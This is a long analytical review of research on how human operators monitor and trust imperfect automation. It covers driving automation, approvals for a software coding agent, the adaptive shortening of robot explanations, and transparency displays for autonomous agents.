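### One hundred trials with an imperfect aid

In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang studied how checking changes over 100 ten-second trials. In each trial, 41 university students had to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair with a joystick, for up to 10 points, and report whether any of four photographs showed a person, for up to 5. They could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second.

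An automated aid signalled "danger" or "safe" for each set of photographs. It was right in 21 of its 30 "danger" signals (70 per cent) and 59 of its 70 "safe" signals (84 per cent), but the researchers did not tell the students this. They measured how often students acted on a "danger" signal without looking at the photographs, which they called blind compliance. They called accepting a "safe" signal without looking blind reliance, which is narrower than the usual meaning of "reliance".

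| Trials | Followed an alarm without looking | Followed a "safe" signal without looking | Tracking score (out of 250) | Detection score (out of 125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 29% | 44% | 156 | 102 |
| 26–50 | 42% | 57% | 182 | 99 |
| 51–75 | 53% | 63% | 200 | 100 |
| 76–100 | 54% | 65% | 202 | 99 |

Students' total scores rose, but only because they got better at tracking. They spent 89 per cent of their time on the tracking display in the first quarter and 94 per cent in the last. The aid therefore seems to have freed their attention for tracking without making them better at finding people in the photographs. Some of the improvement probably came from practice with the joystick.

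Whether it was sensible to stop looking depends on what a look cost. A correct report of a person earned 5 points minus half a point for each second it took, a correct decision not to report earned 5, and a mistake earned nothing. Suppose that a report takes one second without looking and two seconds with a look. The expected detection points are then:

| Signal | Without looking | With a look | Gain from looking |
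|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 0.70 × 4.5 = 3.2 | 0.70 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 4.3 | 1.1 |
| "Safe" | 0.84 × 5 = 4.2 | 0.84 × 5 + 0.16 × 4 = 4.8 | 0.6 |

On these assumed timings, a student who lost 0.9 tracking points with each look should have checked the alarms and accepted the "safe" signals. A better tracker who lost less might have checked both, and a student who lost more might have checked neither. Students could therefore reasonably settle on different strategies.

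The students settled on different strategies. In the first quarter, only four students followed more than 90 per cent of alarms without looking. By the last quarter 16 did, while 15 followed fewer than 10 per cent without looking, according to the results table. (The article's text swaps these two numbers.) The average of 54 per cent therefore describes few of the students. For "safe" signals, the number who nearly always followed without looking rose from eight to 20, and the number who almost never did fell from nine to six. For both types of signal, the increase in students who nearly always followed without looking was statistically significant, but the decrease in those who almost never did was not.

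Schuler and Yang conclude that most operators eventually either follow the automation or discard it, but the claim that they discard it is doubtful. A student who looked at the photographs after every alarm would score zero for blind compliance, but would still be using the alarms as a cue to look. The alarms were less accurate than the "safe" signals, and more students kept checking them, as would be expected if students were monitoring selectively. The clearest evidence of selective monitoring would be the number of students who checked the alarms but accepted the "safe" signals, which the article does not report.

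The students also received feedback on their performance after every trial, so even a student who never looked at the photographs could find out that following the aid had lost them points. The students were therefore not caught in the same loop as the office worker. Drivers rarely get such feedback about things they did not see.

### How long a failure lowers trust

An operator who sees a failure has a reason to watch more closely, but the effect on trust can be brief. Two simulator experiments tested this with cars that could overtake on a motorway by themselves. Drivers rated their trust repeatedly on a seven-point scale.

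In the first experiment, all 31 drivers experienced a mild malfunction during practice, in which the car slowed and stopped at the side of the road. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned again halfway through the main drive. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but returned to 5.74 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. At the end of the automated overtaking, they trusted the car about as much as the drivers who had no malfunction in the main drive.

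The second experiment, with 47 drivers, tested whether advance information would prevent the fall in trust. Some drivers learned beforehand that reflections could interfere with the sensors and how the car would respond. This time, only these drivers experienced a malfunction during practice. When the car malfunctioned in the main drive, the informed drivers' average trust fell only from 5.75 to 5.67, while the other drivers' average fell from 5.60 to 5.13 before recovering.

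The fall and recovery were statistically significant only for the uninformed drivers. But the analysis tested each group separately instead of comparing the falls between groups, and the groups had only 12 and 11 drivers. The benefit of advance information is therefore plausible but not well established.

The quick recovery does not prove that the drivers were complacent, because the car had stopped safely and they had learned that it could malfunction without hurting them. The ratings also do not show whether drivers watched the road more closely afterwards. But if trust can recover within minutes, one mild failure is probably not enough to keep an operator watchful for months.

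### Five commutes through a simulated city

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, measured where drivers looked and how much they trusted the car. Across two studies, 45 people each drove the same 25-minute simulated city commute five times, with a day or two between drives. The car steered and controlled its speed, but the driver had to supervise it. The researchers asked drivers to imagine going home after a busy day, and put a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach.

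Drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but a camera system tracked their gaze. It warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within any 30-second period.

In the first study, the car handled every situation correctly until the end of the last drive. In the second, it reached five limits on each drive, such as heavy rain or certain left turns. Each time, the system used a message and a sound to ask the driver to take control four seconds before it switched off.

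In both studies, the car failed without warning near the end of the fifth drive. It did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign or to a construction barrier across its lane, and the display still showed the system as active. At 30 km/h, a driver had about 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

In the first study, drivers' trust was higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first, but they looked away from the road about 20 per cent of the time throughout. The gaze warnings may have prevented a larger change. Individual glances away seemed to become longer over the first four drives, but the researchers did not test this statistically. In the fifth drive, glances were again about as long as in the second, perhaps because drivers expected something unusual in the last session.

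The two groups responded differently to the barrier:

| | No announced limits | Five announced limits per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Had not intervened by the time they passed the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Of these, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced announced limits responded faster than those who had not (p = 0.039). In a random pair with one driver from each group, the driver who had experienced the limits would respond sooner about 67 per cent of the time. This estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 51 to 84 per cent).

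Nkusi and colleagues conclude that announced limits calibrate trust and sustain monitoring. This may be right, but the two studies took place months apart and the researchers did not randomly assign drivers to them. The group with announced limits trusted the system less before its first drive (p = 0.017), so the limits cannot explain all the difference in trust.

These drivers had also taken over about 20 times before the final session, so practice may have made them faster even if they watched the road no more closely. They spent more time looking at the instrument panel, which the researchers interpret as better monitoring. But the requests to take over appeared on that panel, so some drivers may have been waiting for a warning, which would not help them if the automation failed without one.

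The studies also can't show that familiarity made anyone slower to react, because nobody encountered the barrier on their first drive. Researchers could test this by giving new drivers the same failure. Still, three of the 45 drivers hit the barrier, even though they had almost six seconds to avoid it and the gaze warnings followed current standards.

### Six to eight weeks of commuting

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, followed 30 drivers in Utah who had never used partial automation. Each driver commuted for six to eight weeks in one of five car models that could steer and control their own speed. Cameras recorded the driver, the road and whether the automation was on.

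The researchers told the drivers not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week, which allowed a fairer comparison between automated and manual driving. Drivers otherwise choose when to switch automation on. If they use it mainly on easy stretches of road, comparing those stretches with the ones they drive manually also compares easy roads with hard ones.

Drivers used the automation for more than 70 per cent of their motorway driving, and this share did not change significantly over the weeks. They used it less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving more demanding. This is decent evidence that they relied on it selectively, but it does not show how closely they watched the road while it was on.

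The cars issued more warnings as the weeks passed (p = 0.002), which Strayer and colleagues take as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. But 29 of the 30 drivers had cars that warned them about too little pressure on the steering wheel, not about where they were looking. Some drivers treated the warnings as a nuisance and silenced them with a gentle push on the wheel. The increase may therefore mean that drivers had learned how long they could leave the wheel alone, not that they were watching the road less.

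Drivers also did more non-driving tasks at the wheel over time, including texting. They texted more with the automation on than when they chose to drive manually, but not significantly more than on days when they were told not to use it. The increase over the weeks was similar with and without automation. One table gives p = 0.03 for a difference between these trends across all the activities combined, but the test statistic beside it (F = 1.18) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3, so the table probably contains a misprint.

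Automation may therefore not have caused the increase. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car and to being filmed. But the days without automation are an imperfect comparison, because a driver who gets into the habit of texting on four automated commutes a week may keep texting on the fifth. A group that drove the same cars manually throughout would have helped to separate these explanations.

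Other evidence points more towards complacency. Nkusi and colleagues cite field trials on motorways and similar roads in which drivers using partial automation became more likely over four weeks to be distracted and to take their hands off the wheel. The systems in those trials dated from 2017 and monitored drivers differently than newer systems do.

### Less attention or less effort

Strayer and colleagues also tested their drivers on the road before and after the weeks of commuting. A device on the driver's arm vibrated every few seconds, and the driver pressed a button as soon as they felt it. Slower responses suggest that driving is taking up more of the driver's attention.

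| Road and mode | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight motorway, automation on | 476 ms | 439 ms | −37 ms |
| Straight motorway, manual | 431 ms | 419 ms | −12 ms |
| Winding mountain motorway, automation on | 483 ms | 479 ms | −4 ms |
| Winding mountain motorway, manual | 435 ms | 434 ms | −1 ms |

The manual drives give a rough estimate of how much people improved at pressing the button. Subtracting that improvement leaves a fall in response time of 25 milliseconds on the straight motorway and only 3 on the winding one. After several weeks, supervising the automation apparently took less attention on the easy road but about as much as before on the difficult one.

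The researchers describe this as a decrease in drivers' attention to driving. But supervising may also have become easier, so that drivers could watch just as well with less effort. Even in the second test, drivers responded more slowly with the automation on than when they drove manually. Recordings of brain activity showed no significant change in workload or visual engagement.

The drivers' own reports do not settle the question. Twenty drivers completed all four surveys during the study, rating their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Their agreement that they did more unrelated things with the automation on rose from 2.60 to 3.25, but their agreement that they were totally focused on the road also rose, from 3.90 to 4.10. They may have become better at choosing safe moments for other activities, or they may be poor judges of their own attention.

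To tell complacency from skill, researchers would need to know which hazards the drivers missed. A driver who glances at a phone on an empty road and looks up before a junction is taking some risk but still monitoring selectively, unlike one who glances at the phone at the junction.

### Fewer approvals of a software agent

People who supervise software agents face a similar choice. They can require a coding agent, which writes and runs software for them, to ask permission before each action, or they can let it work and interrupt when something looks wrong. A user who approves fewer actions individually after a few months may have become complacent, or may have learned which actions need attention.

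Suppose that an agent takes 100 actions, of which five are harmful. Ten of the actions delete files or change a live database, and four of the harmful ones are among them. The numbers are invented, but they show how little a count of approvals reveals:

| What the user does | Approvals | Harmful actions the user sees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and decides on every action | 95 | 5 |
| Approves every action without reading | 100 | 0 |
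| Reads only the ten risky actions | 6 | 4 |
| Reads ten actions at random | 9 or 10 | 0.5 |

The user who approves every action without reading it gives the most approvals and knows the least about what the agent is doing. This is closest to what Schuler and Yang call blind reliance, because the user assumes without checking that nothing is wrong. The user who reads only the risky actions gives the fewest approvals but sees most of the harmful ones. Supervision could therefore improve, worsen or stay the same when approvals fall.

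If experienced users approve fewer actions but interrupt more often, complacency is a less likely explanation for the drop in approvals, because someone who has stopped watching has little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. And users who had bad experiences with the agent may have left, so those who remain may differ from beginners in more than their experience.

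A better test would plant known mistakes in the agent's work, some trivial and some serious, and see which ones users catch as they gain experience. Complacent users would miss more of both kinds, while selective users would miss more trivial mistakes but keep catching the serious ones. The users of the tweet-writing workflow decided with practice which steps deserved their time, but nobody tested what they missed in the other steps.

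Selective users also face a milder version of the office worker's problem. Someone who reads only the ten risky actions learns nothing about the other 90, one of which is harmful in this example. If their idea of what is risky is wrong, they can't discover this until the damage appears. Reading a few of the other actions at random would take little time and give them some chance of noticing the mistake earlier.

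## How the need for explanation changes with experience

An operator who checks a system less often will probably also ask it fewer questions. Experienced operators who ask fewer questions may still need as much explanation, because wanting an explanation, benefiting from it and needing it are different things. Operators want an explanation when they wonder why the system did something. They benefit from it if it improves their understanding or their work, and they need it if they cannot act safely without it.

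Experience can take away an operator's wish for an explanation while the need remains. A new driver whose adaptive cruise control (ACC) slows the car on an empty road may badly want to know why, even if the answer wouldn't change what they do next. The same driver might predict the car better after learning how the sensor works, although plenty of people drive safely without knowing. A driver who has never seen ACC miss a motorcycle has no reason to ask whether it can, but still needs to know that it can.

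### Explanation as the smallest correction

A theory from robotics gives one reason explanations might shrink with experience. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot's plan puzzles people when their model of the robot differs from the one it plans with. They propose that the robot explain its plan by correcting the person's model just enough for the plan to make sense, which they call model reconciliation.

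Let *M*_R be the robot's model and *M*_H the operator's idea of it. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π according to model *M*, and *C**(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan that *M* allows. The robot's plan is the best one by its own model, so *C*(π, *M*_R) = *C**(*M*_R). If *C*(π, *M*_H) is greater than *C**(*M*_H), the operator can think of a better plan, and the robot's choice looks wrong. A complete explanation is a set of true corrections that turns *M*_H into a new model *M*′, in which

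*C*(π, *M*′) = *C**(*M*′)

The smallest such set is the minimally complete explanation. The robot could also avoid explaining by doing what the operator expects, but the expected plan may be slower or impossible.

Suppose that a hospital robot delivers medicine from the pharmacy to a ward, and that the operator thinks all four routes are open:

| Route | Length | What the robot knows on Monday |
|---|---|---|
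| Main corridor | 60 m | Closed all week for repairs |
| Lift lobby | 80 m | Has a door the robot cannot open |
| Service corridor | 110 m | Open |
| Basement | 150 m | Open |

On Monday the robot takes the service corridor, which looks 50 metres too long to the operator. The robot has to mention both the repairs and the door, because an operator who knew only about the repairs would think the lift lobby was the best route, and one who knew only about the door would still favour the main corridor. On Tuesday the robot takes the same route and doesn't need to explain anything. On Wednesday the hospital bans robots from the service corridor at mealtimes, so the robot goes through the basement. The operator expected it to use the service corridor, so it has to mention only the ban. Over the three days the robot has stated three facts, whereas a robot that gave all its reasons every time would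 have stated seven.

In a long partnership, a longer explanation is sometimes better than the shortest one that works today. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its body before moving. Tucking the arm also lowers the body. To an operator who knows none of this, tucking looks like a wasted step, and learning that the robot can move only with its arm tucked is enough to justify it. But if the operator later learns that the body must also be low, they will expect a separate step to lower it, and the plan will look wrong again. A slightly longer explanation, that the body must be low and that tucking the arm lowers it, avoids this problem. Sreedharan and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic, meaning that nothing else the operator learns about the robot can undo it.

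People also keep explanations short in this way, but mainly when someone asks them to. In a follow-up that shares the 2017 paper's main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked 22 participants to play the robot and justify its routes by correcting a teammate's outdated map. Most of the 12 given no instruction about length marked every difference between the maps, while most of the 10 told to use as little information as possible gave minimally complete explanations. The maps differed in only a few places and nobody was in a hurry, so marking everything took little effort. Many participants also added written comments, which suggests they did not think corrections to the map were enough.

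In practice, the main difficulty is knowing what the operator believes. The 2017 paper assumes that the robot has the operator's model and that the operator can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) surveys systems that try to correct people's understanding of their own tasks, and notes that all of them treat the machine's estimate of that understanding as correct. The delivery robot can stay silent on Tuesday only if the operator listened on Monday and is still on duty.

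### Why shorter messages can work better

Unnecessary explanation takes time and may also do harm. In 2003 Slava Kalyuga and colleagues reviewed research on what they called the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices stops helping more knowledgeable learners and can hinder them. Novice electrical trainees learned more from wiring diagrams with explanatory text, but as they gained knowledge they did better with the diagram alone. The usual explanation is that people can hold only a little in mind at once. Novices need the text to make sense of the diagram, while experts spend effort matching the text to what they already know.

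Redundant explanations can also confuse people. Mueller and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, under which listeners expect a speaker to say only what is needed. So if a system explains something the operator already understands, the operator may wonder whether they have misunderstood it.

Research on human teams supports shorter messages too. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty (1999) trained teams of naval officers to adapt to stress by relying more on their shared understanding and less on explicit requests. In simulated missions, the trained teams performed better than untrained ones, and their members more often passed on information before anyone asked for it. In one version of the training, the leader also gave regular short briefings on the situation. The teams therefore asked and answered fewer questions while still telling one another what was new.

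Neither result shows that explanations should get shorter just because time has passed. The expertise reversal effect depends on what learners know, and drivers may use adaptive cruise control for months without learning its limits. The naval teams had trained together, and each member could judge what the others needed to hear. A machine that can't judge this may leave out information its operator needs when it sends short messages.

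A safer way to shorten explanations is to leave out what the operator can see. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) describes a robot that does not explain the effects of its actions when the operator can watch them happen. But operators may not notice everything they can see. Volvo drivers, for example, often missed the steering symbol.

### Four rounds with a failing robot

*Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations can become shorter as people get used to a robot. Fifty-five people who had never worked physically with a robot helped one put household objects on a shelf, in four rounds of four objects. By design, the robot failed with nine of the 16 objects. It could not pick some up, others were too heavy for it to carry, and others belonged on a lower shelf that its arm did not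 reach. The researchers tried to choose objects that would not give the failure away in advance (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots*, 2023).

After each failure, the robot shook its head and usually asked for help. In the low-level message, it named the failed action and made a brief request, such as "Place it for me". In the medium-level message, it added the cause. In the high-level message, it also mentioned the last successful step and made the request more specific, such as asking the person to use the part of the shelf that the robot could not reach.

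Three groups heard the same level throughout. For a fourth group the explanation decayed slowly, from high to medium to low to gestures alone. For a fifth it dropped from high to low after the first round and stayed there. Each group had 11 people. The differences were clearest for objects that belonged on the lower shelf:

| Group | Correct in round 3 | Correct in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
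| Always medium | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Always high | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Slow decay | 5 of 11 (low) | 2 of 11 (gestures only) |
| Rapid decay | 7 of 11 (low) | 4 of 11 (low) |

(The article's tables appear to swap rounds 3 and 4. The figures here follow its text.)

Nobody had to place an object on the lower shelf in round 2, so both decaying groups had heard exactly one full explanation of this failure before round 3. Twelve of these 22 people got it right in that round, compared with two of the 11 who had heard only low-level messages. This suggests that a short message works better after a full one, but the evidence from so few people is inconclusive (p ≈ 0.07 on an exact test). Practice alone did not help the group that always heard the low-level message, in which two people succeeded in round 1 and two in each later round.

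Khanna and colleagues conclude that people still needed explanations in round 4, because the slow-decay group did worse when the messages stopped. But the rapid-decay group also had three fewer successes in round 4 than in round 3, even though its message did not change. Forgetting or chance could explain both declines. They also conclude that the decaying groups did about as well as the group that always heard the high-level message. That is generous, because eight people in that group succeeded in round 4, compared with only two and four in the others.

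Other failures needed much less explaining. In round 3 everyone dealt correctly with objects the robot could not pick up, and at least ten of 11 in each group did so with those it could not carry. People could see that the robot had failed to grip something and guess that they should hand it over. They could not tell by looking which shelf an object belonged on, and the low-level message left this out. "Put it on the lower shelf" would have been shorter than the high-level message and supplied the missing fact. The experiment did not include such a message, so it cannot separate the effect of length from that of content.

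People who lacked this fact were not noticeably less satisfied. Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the three levels after the first round (p = 0.29), or between the groups in rounds 3 and 4. The groups were small, but a designer relying on these ratings would have had little reason to improve the low-level message.

### A record of what the operator has heard

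A robot that shortens its explanations by a fixed schedule ignores differences between people. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, built a system that keeps a record for each user. After every explanation, a language model lists what the user has supposedly learned, such as that obstacles can block the robot. When the user asks another question, the system looks for related items on the list and estimates the chance that the user still remembers each one:

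*P* = e^(−*λt*)

Here *t* is the time since the explanation and *λ* sets how fast the user forgets. If the chance that the user remembers is 90 per cent after a week, the formula gives 64 per cent after 30 days. The system shortens its answer more when it finds closely related items that the user probably remembers.

The researchers tested several versions on simulated conversations with a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot. The version they considered the best compromise shortened explanations by 39 per cent on average when the simulated user had heard about the topic a week earlier, and by 26 per cent after a month. It shortened explanations of new topics by only 3 to 4 per cent. A less strict version found 83 per cent of the relevant items on the list after a week, compared with 50 per cent, but it also shortened explanations of new topics by about 24 per cent, so an operator would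 lose details they had never heard.

All of the data were synthetic and no people used the system, so the results show that it can shorten explanations selectively, but not that people would understand them. Gebellí and colleagues plan a user study to test this.

The system also records what it has told people, which may differ from what they learned. Someone who asks about the same topic a week later may not have understood the first answer, but the system would give them a shorter one. Its forgetting curve treats all facts alike, although a fact that an operator sees confirmed every day should probably fade more slowly than a limit they never encounter. The researchers suggest that a later version could account for what users have experienced.

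### Operators who have stopped asking

These ways of shortening explanations all rely on some sign that operators understand, such as time spent with the system or a plan that no longer looks wrong to them. But operators who are familiar with the system may stop asking for explanations while they are still mistaken.

Model reconciliation does not prevent this. Suppose a second operator has never heard about the door in the lift lobby and thinks the robot avoids the lobby because of the crowds. During the day the route looks right, so the smallest explanation is empty and the operator has nothing to ask. At night they send an urgent delivery, expecting the robot to go through the empty lobby. The robot will then have to tell them about the door, but the delivery will already be late. Such a mistake can last for months, as it did among the drivers with weak models and high confidence that Carney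 and colleagues studied.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) tests the objection with a real self-driving car. The researchers modified the part of the car's software that chooses its path so that it showed what the choice was based on. The dashboard displayed percentages for concepts such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to cyclist". A safety driver, ready to take over, supervised the car on a private track.

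In two cases the display corrected the driver's explanation of a surprise. In the first, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pickup zone, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. The display indicated nearby parked cars instead, and the car drove on once the driver moved it away from them. In the second, the car stopped beside a traffic cone. The display indicated a stopped vehicle, although there was none, and the car stopped there again after the researchers removed the cone.

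The third case matters more here because the car did nothing surprising. It stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the display's figure for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver gradually noticed this and began the tests at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the software choosing the path received no information about cyclists and had picked paths that would have hit the cyclist. An emergency backup had been stopping the car. Without the display, each stop would have looked like evidence that the car could handle cyclists, and a driver would have had no reason to ask for an explanation.

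The researchers showed replays of these three events to nine drivers and engineers from Motional, the company that developed the car, and to 30 members of the public. Participants judged possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something were different, and rated their confidence. They then watched the same replay with the display and answered again. Beliefs improved for eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 lay people, and the pattern of changes was similar in both groups. People whose beliefs improved also tended to make better predictions.

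This supports the objection, because people who worked with such cars still benefited from explanation, but it doesn't prove that they needed it. "Improved" could mean becoming surer of a right answer, so some experts may have been right from the start. No comparison group watched the replays twice without the display, and the researchers had picked events that had already misled a safety driver. Nine experts are also too few to show that expertise makes no difference. The study compared experts with lay people but didn't follow anyone as they gained experience, so it cannot show when operators stop asking for explanations.

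In a larger online experiment with a comparison group, 51 of the 99 participants analysed saw the concepts and the other 48 saw the car's speed and steering. Everyone watched six surprising and six unsurprising clips from public roads in Las Vegas. During filming, a person drove the car while the software ran in the background. After each clip, participants answered questions about what the car had detected, why it acted as it did and what it would do if the situation were different.

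| What the questions tested | Surprising events | Unsurprising events |
|---|---|---|
| What the car had detected | +1.29 | +0.09 |
| Why it acted as it did | +1.00 | −0.51 |
| What it would do if something changed | +0.61 | −0.14 |

The figures are differences between the groups in standard deviations, with positive numbers in favour of the concepts. All three differences for surprising events were statistically significant. None was significant for unsurprising events, and Kenny and colleagues conclude that explanations did no harm there. But the difference of −0.51 would have been significant on its own (p ≈ 0.01) and was not significant only because of a correction for running several tests. Explaining routine behaviour may therefore have made it slightly harder to understand. This would fit the research on redundant guidance, although the participants were not experts and the result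 needs repeating.

Operators also have to interpret the display. On average across the concepts, only 23 per cent of its detections were correct. A false detection can still be informative, as with the stopped vehicle that wasn't there, but only to an operator who knows that the display shows what the software is responding to, which may not match the road.

### Which explanations can shrink

Experience can replace an explanation if the operator repeatedly sees the same fact confirmed. This is often true of the reasons for routine behaviour. An operator who has heard why the delivery robot uses the service corridor, and sees it do so every day, needs no reminder. Operators still need explanations of exceptions, because they may go months without encountering one. They also need to know when the robot is uncertain, because its uncertainty varies from case to case. An operator who knows that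 the robot finds the right room 98 times in 100 cannot tell from that figure that it is unsure about today's room. After a change, past experience can be misleading. Mueller and colleagues note that good human teams update one another about changes that some members may have missed.

| Content | Message to a new operator | Message to a familiar operator |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reason | Service corridor, because of the repairs and the lobby door | Service corridor |
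| Exception | The robot cannot open the door to this ward | The same |
| Uncertainty | The room number is hard to read and may be wrong | The same |
| Change | From today, no robots in the service corridor at mealtimes | The same |

The rule for deciding when to check a system also helps to explain this difference. A message is worth giving if *qL* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that the operator doesn't know the fact, *L* is now the loss from acting without it, and *c* is now the burden of giving the message. Familiarity may lower *q*, but it doesn't change *L*. Suppose that a message takes five seconds and a familiar operator has a 5 per cent chance of not knowing its content. If the message gives a routine reason that the operator would otherwise spend 20 seconds wondering about, the expected loss is one second, and the robot should leave it out. If the message is that the robot cannot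 open the ward's door, and a wasted trip takes ten minutes, the expected loss is 30 seconds, and the robot should leave it out only if *q* is below 0.8 per cent.

The warning must cover only the exceptions that affect the delivery the robot is about to make. If it listed all 20 doors every time, 19 of them would be irrelevant to the job, and operators would soon stop reading the list.

A designer also needs better evidence than silence that an operator understands the robot's choice of route. Before it stops explaining why it takes the usual route, the robot could ask the operator which way it would go if the lift lobby were empty. An operator who expects it to go through the lobby still needs to be told about the door.

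## What to tell the operator before, during and after the work

A designer who knows which facts an operator needs must then decide when to give them. Researchers have mostly tested transparency on displays that operators read while they work. These displays suit information about the system's current state, but a busy operator may have no time to read more than that. A system also cannot display what it has not detected. If adaptive cruise control (ACC) fails to detect a motorcycle, for example, the dashboard will not show a warning about it.

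### Sorting the information

Many designers of these displays use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. An agent here is a robot or a piece of software that pursues goals with some independence. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe three levels of information:

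- Level 1 is what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 is why it is doing this, including the constraints it has considered.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is.

For ACC, level 1 might be that the car is following a van at 65, level 2 that it slowed because it detected the van, and level 3 that it will return to 70 when the van moves over.

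Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory had sorted the information differently in 2013, by subject. He described four models that a robot should convey to the people who work with it:

| Lyons's model | What the robot conveys | Example for ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Its purpose and design | It adjusts the speed; the driver still watches the road |
| Task | What it is doing and how well that is going | It is keeping the chosen gap behind a van |
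| Analytic | The principles by which it decides | It slows for what its sensor registers as a vehicle ahead |
| Environment | The conditions around it and what they imply | Heavy rain may make vehicles harder to detect |

Lyons also thought that a robot should show what it knows about its human partner and how the two divide the work.

*Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) combines the two schemes by applying the SAT levels to each of Lyons's models. Its example is a system that helps Air Force operators stop small drones. At level 1 the system lists the actions the operator may take against a drone, at level 2 it names the rule of engagement that allows or forbids each action, and at level 3 it predicts how the list will change as the drone moves.

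Barber and colleagues think designers have neglected the analytic model, which operators need most when a system behaves strangely. It also helps operators interpret a simple display. For example, a dashboard may show no vehicle ahead, which is level 1 information, when the driver can see a motorcycle. A driver who knows that ACC slows only for what it registers will recognise the empty display as a reason to brake, but one who doesn't know this may not notice anything wrong. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) likewise lists a system's limits and possible errors among the things people need to understand about it.

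### Tests of transparent displays

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the SAT levels with students who directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first and second choice of plan. Every student completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent.

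Students performed better, trusted the agent more and found the system more usable as transparency rose. Their workload and response times did not increase. Chen and colleagues suggest that if an agent lists the constraints behind its plan, an operator who knows that one of them no longer matters can tell the agent to ignore it.

However, operators can also score better just by agreeing more often. Five of the eight recommendations in each block were right, so a student who accepted a share *a* of them at random would make the right decision with probability

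(5/8)*a* + (3/8)(1 − *a*) = 3/8 + *a*/4

Raising *a* from 0.6 to 0.9 would lift the expected score from 52.5 to 60 per cent without improving understanding. This concern is realistic, because Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that transparency can make people more inclined to agree with advice. But according to Chen and colleagues, the students were best at both accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had all three levels. More frequent agreement therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement.

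When other researchers repeated the study with a slightly different screen, students again performed best with the most information but took longer to respond. In another experiment, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They understood the robot's reasoning better when the display included its predictions, though the effect was small. Also displaying the robot's uncertainty did not help further.

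An experiment with an agent called RoboLeader suggests that one extra detail can cancel the benefit of an explanation. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while RoboLeader recommended route changes. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and some saw both the reason and how old the information was. Participants who saw the reason but not the age chose routes better and were less complacent than those who saw no reason. Those who also saw the age did about as badly as those who saw no reason, yet they reported more trust than those who saw the reason without the age.

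Chen and colleagues think the age of a report was hard to interpret, because an hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog had since cleared or spread. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and explanations seemed to hurt the performance of people who rated themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

The evidence for the SAT model is mixed. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, judged the evidence too inconsistent to validate the model. They found that researchers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays, so two studies of "level 2" may not have tested the same thing. Mercado and colleagues reported increases in trust, but some of these appeared only in particular blocks of missions. The studies support giving operators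 a clear reason for a recommendation, but not adding information just to fill all three levels.

Tests with professional operators give a further reason for caution. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators, which reproduce the operation of a whole plant. In the first two, the displays showed how the automation controlling individual components worked, including interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. The crews benefited in both.

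In the third experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures itself, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the same benefits as before. They warn against assuming that what works for components will work for agents that run a whole procedure. But both the type of automation and the position of the information had changed, so the extra displays may have been the problem. Researchers could separate the two effects by putting the same information about the agent in the displays that crews already use.

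### Moving explanations out of the task

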